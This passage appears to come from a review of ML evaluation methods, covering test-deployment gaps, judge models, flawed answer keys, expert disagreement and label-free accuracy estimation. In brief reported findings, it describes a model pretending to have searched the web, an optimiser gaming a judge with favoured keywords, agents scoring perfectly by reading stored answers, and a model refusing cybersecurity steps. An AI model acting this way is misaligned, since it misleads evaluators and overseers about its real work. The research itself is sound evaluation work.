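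OWE-Bench relies on hidden test cases, whereas Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with actual use. They took people's conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, they counted the same kinds in real conversations. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.75 when they used recent conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, so a closer match to the expected inputs improved the predictions.

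For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. Both figures come from a subset where the researchers could compare the two approaches. But the method's predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

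The worst prediction, which was too low by a factor of 21, concerned a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The error came mainly from differences between the researchers' software and the software in real use, rather than from the conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. To predict performance in use, a developer therefore has to match the equipment and software around a system as well as its inputs.

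*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) suggests dividing the gap between test and use into one part for each assumption that fails. The size of each part depends on the order in which a tester drops the assumptions, so the division is only a rough guide to which assumptions most need checking.

### Whether training data should be representative

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that representative training data make a system fair. Examples do not all have the same effect on the finished model, and some learning algorithms deliberately give certain examples more weight. Nessler and colleagues would let developers add rare cases, alter images or create artificial ones, and would judge only the finished model. They consider rules that restrict the design of training data futile at best.

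Representative training data don't guarantee good performance, and departing from the true proportions can even help. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a representative set of 50,000 contains about 1,000 of them. Adding 10,000 more X-rays of collapsed lungs makes the set less representative, but probably makes the system better at finding them.

The sepsis model is the best argument for examining the training data anyway. Its labels recorded what doctors had noticed and hospitals had billed for, and a random test with the same labels would not have exposed this flaw. Anyone who read Epic's definition of sepsis could have questioned the model before a hospital installed it. Nessler and colleagues could answer that their test starts from the risks to patients, so the tester would have chosen a better definition. But the tester first has to notice that the old definition is faulty, and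 examining the training data is a good way to do that.

Training data can also show where a limited test needs more cases. A random sample of 500 X-rays might include only five from a rare type of scanner, too few to show how often the system fails on them. If the training data contained no images from this scanner, it makes sense to collect a few hundred more for the test. The review of kidney injury models also found that performance often dropped sharply on external data when models were trained at a single centre with little variety among its patients.

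These arguments support knowing what the training data contain and how people labelled them, and including every relevant kind of case, though not necessarily in its natural proportion. The test data should reflect the natural proportions unless the tester reweights the results.

### What a developer should state

The table lists what a hospital would need from the developer of the triage system to judge each claim.

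| | The system learned its task | The system will work at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of test cases | The hospitals and years behind the training and test data, and how the developer split them | How the tester sampled the clinic's X-rays, over what period, and what the sample left out |
| Overlap with training data | Any shared patients or hospitals, and the results of a search for near-duplicates | The same, and whether the developer tuned the system on the clinic's past patients |
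| Differences between the sets | Differences from the training data, with confidence intervals | Differences from the clinic's current X-rays, with confidence intervals and limits set in advance |
| Correct answers | Who labelled each set, and by what rules | Whether the clinic defines "urgent" in the same way |
| Conditions of the test | The exact version of the system | The same, with the scanners, software and alarm setting the clinic will use |
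| Results | Accuracy on new patients and, separately, on new hospitals | Accuracy at the clinic, the share of urgent cases there, and the share of alarms that were correct |

A developer who sells to several clinics should report separate results for each. Axis Communications does this with its people counters, scoring each scene on its own because conditions differ so much between places. If the developer has no X-rays from a clinic, the report should list that clinic as "not tested", however well the system did on the city hospitals' patients.

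## Can checks, judges or experts replace missing correct answers?

A clinic can collect a random sample of its own X-rays in a day, but finding out which of those patients needed urgent care may take months, and for some patients nobody will ever know. A developer who lacks correct answers can check whether the system's outputs are consistent with one another, compare them with the outputs of other systems or of an expert's program, or have people or a *judge model* (an AI model that grades another's outputs) assess them. Each of these substitutes catches some errors and misses others.

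### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for two or more inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but knows that sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*. The tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

A program that always returns twice the sine passes this test, because both results double. It would fail a second relation, sin²*x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, because its squared results add up to 4. But a program that returns −sin *x* satisfies both relations and is wrong almost everywhere. Checking it against one known answer, sin(π/2) = 1, would reveal the error.

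Learned systems can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. If a tester asks a language model whether Mount Kenya is higher than Kilimanjaro, and then whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount Kenya, one answer should be yes and the other no. A model that wrongly treats Mount Kenya as higher passes this check with two wrong answers. Similarly, a slight change in an X-ray's brightness should not change the triage system's answer, but a system that marks every X-ray as routine also passes that test. So does one that recognises collapsed lungs by the drainage tubes used to treat them, because the tube is still visible in the brighter image.

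Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that the method is only as good as the relations, and that finding good ones takes expert knowledge. Some relations that seem obvious are false. A mirrored photograph of a shark still shows a shark, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which a radiologist would have good reason to investigate.

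### Comparison with other systems

In *differential testing*, a tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and investigates any disagreement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a tool, CRADLE, that ran 30 models on three software frameworks for neural networks and found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies. These differences are easy to interpret because the same model should produce almost the same numbers in every framework. A disagreement between two separately trained triage systems about an X-ray is harder to interpret, because one system may be wrong or the case may be borderline.

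The method detects a fault only if at least one system gives a different output, so it misses errors that all of them share. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows that shared errors are common. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and all 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 of them. If each classifier missed a quarter of the images independently, the chance of all 66 missing a particular one would be less than one in 10<sup>39</sup>. Most of the 1,892 images had wrong labels, but 204 had a correct label and showed a single labelled object, which none of the classifiers named. Comparing the classifiers would flag such an image only if their wrong answers differed.

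All 66 had learned from ImageNet's labels. A comparison is more informative if the systems come from different developers and different data.

### An expert's solution as the yardstick

A tester can also treat an expert's work as the standard. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs for seven stages of a fruit fly study, from tracking the flies in a video to testing whether stimulating certain nerve cells changed how the flies walked. For each stage, the researchers had a *reference solution*, a program scientists had written for the same job.

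Where labels existed, they scored both programs against the labels. The agent passed if

score of agent ≥ (1 − ε) × score of scientist

where ε is a tolerance that the researchers set for each stage with scientists in the field. Where labels did not exist, they compared the two programs' outputs directly, and the agent passed if the largest difference was at most ε. The table gives some of the rules as they applied them.

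| Stage | Compared with | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the flies' bodies | Labels | A tracking score at least as high as the scientist's |
| Locating 21 points on each fly | Labels | An error at most 1.5 times the scientist's |
| Recognising walking | Labels | At least 95% of the scientist's accuracy, averaged over walking and not walking |
| Aligning coordinates | Reference solution | Among other limits, the arena's radius within 2.5 pixels and its centre within 5 |
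| Statistical comparisons | Reference solution | The same verdict on significance at three thresholds, or a *p*-value within 10% |

Without labels, the agent's program is judged by whether it matches the scientist's, so any improvement that labels would reveal counts as an error. Passing such a test shows that scientists could use the agent's program in place of their own without changing their results much, whether or not those results were right.

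Some of the expert's reference solutions were flawed. Agents kept failing the alignment stage on certain experiments until the researchers looked closely and found flipped coordinates in the reference. In another stage, they found a bug in the calculation of angles, and mistakes in the scientist's definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. The reference for the statistical stage excluded some of the data, but the instructions didn't mention this, so agents lost marks for including it. The researchers corrected all of these problems. An expert's solution therefore needs checking too, and a failure that several agents share is a good place to start.

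The choice of tolerance made little difference overall. Of 96 trials, 92% had the same result when the researchers doubled the tolerance and 88% when they halved it. But in the stage that calculated features of the flies' behaviour, all six trials by two of the agents passed at the chosen tolerance and failed at half of it. Horstmann and colleagues suggest, but did not try, a more principled way to set the tolerance, which is to measure how much two scientists differ on the same task. A hospital could similarly compare how much the triage system differs from a radiologist with how much two radiologists differ from each other.

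### Judge models

Free text and long sequences of actions rarely match a reference exactly, so developers increasingly have a judge model grade them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI agent handled a customer's request to an airline or a shop. The benchmark's answer key gives the correct final state of the company's database for each request. A company with real customers has no such key, so it may have a judge model grade the conversation instead.

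Im's main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed by the key. Asking the judge again would not have helped, because it repeated its mistakes.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. Their labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, imply that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% and wrongly failed 1.8%. It agreed with the people on 58.4%, barely more than the 56.8% that passing every conversation would have achieved. The table shows how other judges did on the 120 conversations when they could read each one in full. In 11 of those 120, the agent had made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules.

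| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the company's rules | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the company's rules | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's rules | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
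| Simple check of the database | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly the best judge, and newer models may be better still. But giving it the company's rules made it stricter without making it more accurate. With the rules, it gave a failing grade to 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

The simple check in the table uses no AI. It compares whether the request called for a database change with whether one took place. Its perfect record on the forbidden changes is unsurprising, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change, which is what the check detects. Across all 120 conversations, it was not significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Still, a company could set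 up such a check by deciding, for each type of request, whether the database should change, which is much less work than writing a full answer key.

The human labels, which came from Im and a colleague, also have limits. Before discussing their differences, the two agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2% of conversations, but on whether it had kept to the company's rules in only 65.0%. None of the four graders in the main experiment did better on the second question than always answering "yes" would have.

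Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had an LLM judge rate the quality of 54 collections of code from 1 to 5, and revised its instructions five times to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings. The six versions matched between 42.6% and 51.9% of the reference ratings exactly, with average errors of 0.57 to 0.72 points. Wahi attributes the best result to having the judge write its reasons before the score instead of after. The evidence for this is thin, since that version matched 28 ratings, compared with 25 for the first version and 23 for the one before it.

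Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 collections. A model adjusted to imitate the engineers had rated the other 39, so Wahi was mostly measuring how well one model agreed with another. The judge matched 80% of the engineers' ratings, which implies that it matched about 41% of the model's. Wahi attributes the difference to tuning the judge on the 15 collections. Poorer ratings for the other 39 could also explain part of it.

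The judge gave high scores to two programs with serious faults. One kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would crash it under a steady load. An expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. The other program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error message, but the judge gave it 4 out of 5 and called its error handling defensive.

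A lenient judge does more harm when a developer uses its scores to improve a system. In another of Wahi's tests, a program that rewrote an agent's instructions added a requirement that every explanation include certain keywords the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts. A high score from a judge used in training is therefore weak evidence, much like a high score on leaked test cases.

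A judge needs to be tested against known answers on the kind of cases it will grade. A tester can also use a small labelled sample to correct the judge's average score, though not its individual verdicts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend reading some of the transcripts as well. When a model did surprisingly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks, they read some of its attempts and found that it had refused certain steps as too dangerous. Recording only success or failure would have made these refusals look like a lack of skill.

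### Errors in the answer key

Audits of widely used test sets keep finding wrong answers in their answer keys. People have relabelled ImageNet's validation images twice. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to one relabelling, which started from scratch, and for 15.7% according to the other, in which people accepted or rejected answers that models had proposed. On 14% of the images, the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right.

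Like other searches for failures, a search for difficult cases turns up many wrong labels. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed, 61% had a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard collects images that a strong model could not classify, and 32% of those from ImageNet have no correct label. An auditor who checks only the cases that every system fails will find errors quickly but miss most of them. Guo's figures imply that the images all 66 classifiers missed contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels.

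The same problem affects tests of language models. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. They then withheld 21 of the benchmark's 380 questions from scoring, 19 for revision and 2 for removal. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They confirmed 668 as correct and revised another 1,143.

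Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for errors in seven benchmarks. For each question they estimated the probability that a model would give the answer in the key:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, more steeply if *a* is large. The probability is close to *c* for very weak models and close to *d* for very strong ones. If a question is hard but has the right key, *d* should be near 1, because the best models get it right. If the key is wrong, better models choose it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the formula once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flagged the question if *d* = 0 fitted better.

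Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But the roughly 18,300 unflagged questions still included around 550 bad ones, compared with about 710 among those flagged. These figures also depend on the judgments of GPT-5.4, which Land and Bikel used to decide which questions were bad. The method will flag a correct key if the strongest models all make the same mistake.

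Correcting the answer key can change scores a lot or hardly at all. On the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1 point, which chance could explain. Some of the top ten models still moved by up to two places in the ranking.

Errors in the answer key also limit how high a good system can score. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score on that benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's audit found flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that failed only the flawed tasks would score at most 83.6%. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

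Training an AI system to match a faulty answer key can make the system worse. In one of Wahi's tests on contracts, a software bug labelled some rule-breaking contracts as acceptable. The agent correctly flagged one contract for lacking required tax clauses, but the judge marked this as an error. The program used to improve the agent then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Wrong answers in a key can help detect leaks or tuning, since a system that reproduces them has probably seen the key or been tuned to it. One of Wahi's 47 contract cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. Agents that scored 47 out of 47 had found the answers in stored files, and without access to files the score was 68.1%. Land and Bikel found that one model agreed with wrong reference answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models.

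### When experts disagree

Radiologists often disagree about the same image, and a test that treats the majority's answer as correct can then hide large differences in skill. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, studied 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. If three of the five saw a finding and two did not, another radiologist like them would have a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. On such images even an excellent radiologist will score little better than someone tossing a coin, who would have a 50% chance.

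The researchers compared the majority's answers with those of three other radiologists and several AI models. The table gives the results for medical devices visible in the X-ray, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
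| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The models were 26 points behind the radiologists on images where all five had agreed, but only 5 to 7 points behind on images where the five had split three to two. A test made up mostly of disputed images would therefore have made the models look almost as good as the radiologists, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

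Not all their comparisons are this solid. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall on a combined measure of precision and recall, close to the radiologists' 0.68. On the 162 images where the five had agreed, it scored only 0.35 against 0.70, but only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, too few for a reliable comparison. Even when five radiologists agree, they may all have missed a small collapse that a CT scan would show.

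### Whether there is a correct answer to find

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. Someone has to decide what to measure, which instrument to use, who assigns the labels and which categories they may use, and different decisions would produce different labels. For example, one widely used dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its source had a third category, "unknown edibility", but the dataset's maker merged it with "poisonous", so later users can't tell which of the "poisonous" mushrooms were of unknown edibility.

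Researchers trained a model to classify the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. A model trained with five broader types was right 92% of the time. The right list depends on what it will be used for. Planners choosing a landing site for a rover need a list that separates the types of ground that matter to the rover, so the second model is no use to them if its five types don't do that.

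The opposing view is that many labels record a fact, accurately or not. A mushroom of unknown edibility is either poisonous or it isn't, whatever the dataset says, and a chemist could find out. The flipped coordinates in the fruit fly study were a mistake. Högberg and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that careful reflection on how people made a dataset always reveals alternatives. That is true, but the alternatives are not necessarily equally good. Once a hospital has decided to find out whether a lung has collapsed, a CT scan is a better guide than a radiologist's glance at an X-ray.

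Their argument is stronger where the question itself is unsettled. For example, a more precise scan would not settle how much fluid around a lung makes a case urgent.

A tester can find out why experts disagree by changing one thing at a time. The tester can first show the same experts the same X-rays a few weeks later, without their earlier answers. If they often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is noise, and more time or more readings per image should reduce it. The tester can then give them better evidence, such as a CT scan or the patient's later records. If they now agree, a correct answer existed, but the X-ray did not show it clearly enough or they overlooked it.

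If experts are each consistent but still disagree when they have all the evidence, they are probably applying different standards, and the remedy is a written definition. Im's two annotators tried this after disagreeing about whether agents kept to the company's rules. They decided to judge only the final outcome and ignore missteps that the agent had corrected. Their agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but partly because both now answered "yes" more often, which produces more agreement by chance. The new definition evidently still left much to interpretation.

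A hospital could define "urgent" as needing treatment within four hours, and check old cases against what happened to the patients. The label would then record something measurable, but the four-hour limit would still be the hospital's choice, and a remote clinic might choose a different one. Högberg and colleagues recommend testing a system against more than one ground truth in such cases. If the triage system is right on 95% of cases by the hospital's definition and 88% by the clinic's, both figures can be correct, but each applies only where people use that definition.

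## Can accuracy be estimated with few labels or none?

A clinic may have settled what "urgent" means and still have thousands of X-rays with hardly any confirmed answers. It can easily run the triage system on those X-rays, and the developer can supply a labelled test set from elsewhere. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that working out the system's accuracy at the clinic from these outputs and the labelled set requires a further assumption about how the clinic differs from the source of the labelled data.

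### Identical images, different accuracy

Suppose the system marks an X-ray as urgent whenever it finds a thin line near the edge of the lung. The line may come from a collapsed lung or a harmless fold of skin. The developer has 1,000 labelled X-rays from a screening clinic. Of the 180 with a line, 90 show a collapsed lung. Of the 820 without a line, 10 show a collapsed lung. The system is therefore right on 90 + 810 = 900 X-rays, an accuracy of 90%.

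An emergency department then runs the system on 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, and 500 of them have a line. This could be covariate shift, in which case a line still means a collapsed lung half the time. It could also be label shift, in which case collapsed lungs are more common, but a line still appears on 90% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 10% of those without. If 500 patients have a collapsed lung, 450 of their X-rays and 50 of the others would have a line, which also makes 500.

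| | X-rays | Correct under covariate shift | Correct under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, marked urgent | 500 | 250 | 450 |
| No line, marked routine | 500 | 494 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 744 (74%) | 900 (90%) |

In the first world, the developer could get the right figure by reweighting the old cases to match the new frequency of each kind of image. In the second, the weights would have to match the new frequency of each answer. But the developer cannot tell from the images which world this is, and Garg and colleagues proved that a method that is right in one is wrong in the other. More generally, a method that could find the accuracy of any system without assumptions would also reveal the correct answers. For example, the developer could learn how many lines are collapsed lungs by using the method to find the accuracy of a system that marks them all as urgent.

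A few labels can distinguish the two worlds. If a radiologist labels 20 random images with a line, about 10 should show a collapsed lung in the first world and about 18 in the second. A rule that picks the second world when the count is 15 or more, and the first otherwise, would be wrong at most about 2% of the time.

### Estimates from the system's own outputs

Most label-free methods assume that a system behaves differently when it is wrong. The simplest method uses the system's *average confidence*. The developer takes the probability of the system's top answer for each image, then averages these over all images. This average equals the accuracy if the system is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that it is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 80%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first adjust the probabilities using labelled data. Alternatively, they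 subtract the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on labelled data. If the system is right on 90% of the labelled images, and its average confidence falls from 93% on those images to 88% at the clinic, the estimated accuracy at the clinic is 85%.

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts confident answers instead. If the system is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled cases, the developer finds the confidence threshold that exactly 900 of its answers exceed, say 70%. If 820 of 1,000 answers at the clinic exceed 70%, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The estimate is right if the number of answers above the threshold still matches the number of correct answers on the new data, even if they are not the same answers.

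A third method is to train two versions of the system and treat the share of images on which they agree as the accuracy, which gives too high a figure if they make the same mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement less directly. Across many networks, accuracy on old and new data often follows a straight line, and the paper found that agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same one:

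Φ<sup>−1</sup>(new) = *a* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(old) + *b*

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The developer finds *a* and *b* from agreement, which needs no labels, and then plugs in the known accuracy on old data. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, an accuracy of 90% on old data gives an estimate of 78% on new data. The paper does not claim that the pattern always holds, but a developer can check for it. If agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy usually doesn't either.

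*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy from the size of a network's gradients. The method labels each new image with the system's own answer if its confidence is high, and with a random answer otherwise. It then calculates how much one step of training on these labels would change the network's last layer. A larger change suggests lower accuracy, but the developer needs other labelled datasets to convert the size of the change into an accuracy percentage. The method also assumes that the system makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low.

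A system can be confident and still give nearly every image the same answer, which is often a sign of trouble on new data. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine confidence with a measure of how evenly the system spreads its answers. They report that this works better than confidence alone but has limits when some answers are much more common than others. For example, at a screening clinic where 98% of X-rays are routine, a good triage system would give almost every image the same answer.

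### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues tested several of these methods on data for which they had labels. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration.

| New data | Average confidence | Agreement of two versions | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected images in ImageNet's categories | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other times and places | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
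| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things of familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things of unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects of unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in all six rows, but its accuracy estimates were off by 11 to 18 points when the new images showed kinds of things missing from the training data, such as a new type of animal within a known category. The triage system could similarly be confident and wrong about a disease it never learned to recognise.

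Rare answers also make accuracy harder to estimate, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore adjusted the confidence separately for each answer. Across 197 shifts, including images of skin lesions from other institutions, this reduced the average error of a calibrated version of ATC from 4.5 to 2.9 points. But when the new images came only from the two rarest categories in the training data, the adjusted methods were still off by 21.7 points on average. Estimates of *sensitivity*, the share of cases of a given kind that a system detects, were off by 15.0 points, so they would be of little use to a hospital that wants to know how many collapsed lungs the system misses.

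*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the straight-line method on large language and image models after further training on a task. On questions about Amazon reviews, the method's typical error was 4.9% of the true score, compared with 24.4% for ATC. On new ImageNet photographs, ATC's error was lower, at 3.0% against 8.4%. These comparisons exclude data on which agreement did not follow a line, such as a set of medical images from different laboratories. The method's error also depended on how the models differed from one another. On one set of damaged images, it was 14.6% when the models started from different random values in their last layer and 37.0% when they differed only in the order in which they saw the training data.

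For comparison, if a system is right on 90% of cases, the accuracy measured on 100 random labelled cases is off by about 2.4 points on average, whatever the kind of shift. Label-free estimates are therefore more useful for noticing a change in a running system than for certifying it. Some researchers use disagreement to derive a limit on accuracy rather than a single estimate. *ODD* (2025) produced limits closer to the true accuracy than an earlier method's, but they were wrong somewhat more often.

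### Label-free estimates for language models

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimated the accuracy of nine fairly small language models on science and mathematics benchmarks. They used two labelled benchmarks to train a simple classifier on how uncertain a model was at each step of writing an answer, then predicted the model's accuracy on eight others. The average error was 3 to 15 points, depending on the model, when one training benchmark was easy and the other very hard, and 9 to 19 points when both were of medium difficulty. The choice and number of labelled benchmarks mattered more than the design of the classifier. The typical error was 20 to 27 points with only one labelled benchmark and 6 to 16 with four. Across all the combinations they tried, the best version of ATC had a typical error of 8 points, compared with 13 for their main method.

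Estimates for a whole benchmark could be accurate even when the classifier was hardly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, because errors on individual answers cancelled out. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026) reports something similar for language models that grade written answers and state how confident they are. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded 74% to 79% of answers correctly, and the calibration figures imply that its average confidence was within about 8 to 13 points of its accuracy. But it stated a confidence below 60% for fewer than 1% of its grades, so very few of its mistakes could have been among its low-confidence grades.

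A developer who trusts every answer above some stated confidence may therefore let most errors through. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a threshold on the models' own scores accepted 91.0% of wrong answers. A component trained to predict correctness accepted only 17.9% of them, but also rejected about a quarter of the right answers. Consistency is also a weak basis for choosing a model. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025), the model with the most consistent answers in a group of four was the most accurate one in 60% of cases.

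### Correcting a judge with a few labels

The clinic could use a second triage system as a judge, which passes an output if it matches the judge's own answer. The pass rate alone can be badly misleading. Suppose several systems are right on every case the judge gets right, and also on some cases the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's, so the most accurate system gets the lowest pass rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for tasks with two possible answers. It also shows that a judge that agrees with the labels on 95% of cases can overstate one system's accuracy by up to 5 points and understate another's by up to 5, and so reverse a true difference of almost 10 points.

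*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small labelled sample to correct the pass rate. The estimated accuracy is

(1/*N*) Σ *j<sub>i</sub>* + (1/*n*) Σ (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *j<sub>i</sub>*)

where *j<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the judge passes output *i* and 0 if it does not, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the label shows that the output is right. The first sum covers the *N* unlabelled cases and the second the *n* labelled ones. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 X-rays and a radiologist labels 400 of them, drawn at random. The judge passes 97% of the other 9,600. On the labelled 400 it passes 98%, but the labels show that only 96% of the outputs are right. The judge is 2 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 97% − 2% = 95%.

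The random draw is essential because the clinic has to assume that the judge overrates the system as much on the unlabelled X-rays as on the labelled ones. If the radiologist labelled only the clearest images, the judge might make no mistakes on them, and the estimate would stay at 97%. The same problem arises if the clinic confirms diagnoses only for patients the system marked as urgent.

The variance of the estimate is

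Var(*j*)/*N* + Var(*s* − *j*)/*n*

With thousands of unlabelled cases, the first term is tiny, so the precision depends on the judge's mistakes. The table compares two judges that fit the example. With the 400 labels alone, the standard error would be 0.98 points.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs passed, of 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Right outputs failed, of 384 | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement with the labels | 98% | 96% |
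| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 0.72 points | 1.01 points |
| Number of labels the 400 are worth, with the best weighting | about 750 | about 450 |

Judge B agrees with the labels on 96% of cases and still makes the estimate slightly less precise. To avoid this, the tester can take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the accuracy on the labelled cases alone. With the best weight, the judge never makes the result less precise. For Judge B, this puts a weight of about 0.45 on the corrected estimate. In practice, the tester has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels.

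The correction also gives reliable margins of error. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a judge's raw scores, and none contained the true value. With a related correction, about 95% did. They also checked the judge on a small labelled sample from each system. One system, which they had included to try to mislead the method, failed this check, so the method gave no estimate for it.

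### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the tested system is right. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels, however many unlabelled cases it grades. In this situation, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to count. A new model that outperforms every available judge is a typical example, and also the one for which testers would most like to save labels.

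The proof applies when verdicts are right-or-wrong and labelled cases are drawn at random. It covers any method that is correct on average and uses only the verdicts and labels. If the judge gives probabilities instead, the same limit holds for prediction-powered inference, though perhaps not for every other method. The limit also applies to human judges who are less accurate than the system. A better judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit is a factor of four. Judge A is this accurate, but its actual gain is just under a factor of two, even with unlimited unlabelled X-rays. Larger savings are most likely where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

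In tests on two language model benchmarks, right-or-wrong verdicts from a model could less than double the effective number of human labels, and often added far less, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. A more recent judge, GPT-5.2, matched people's preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). If each chatbot wins about half its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, verdicts this accurate could make 400 human labels as useful as about 460 at most.

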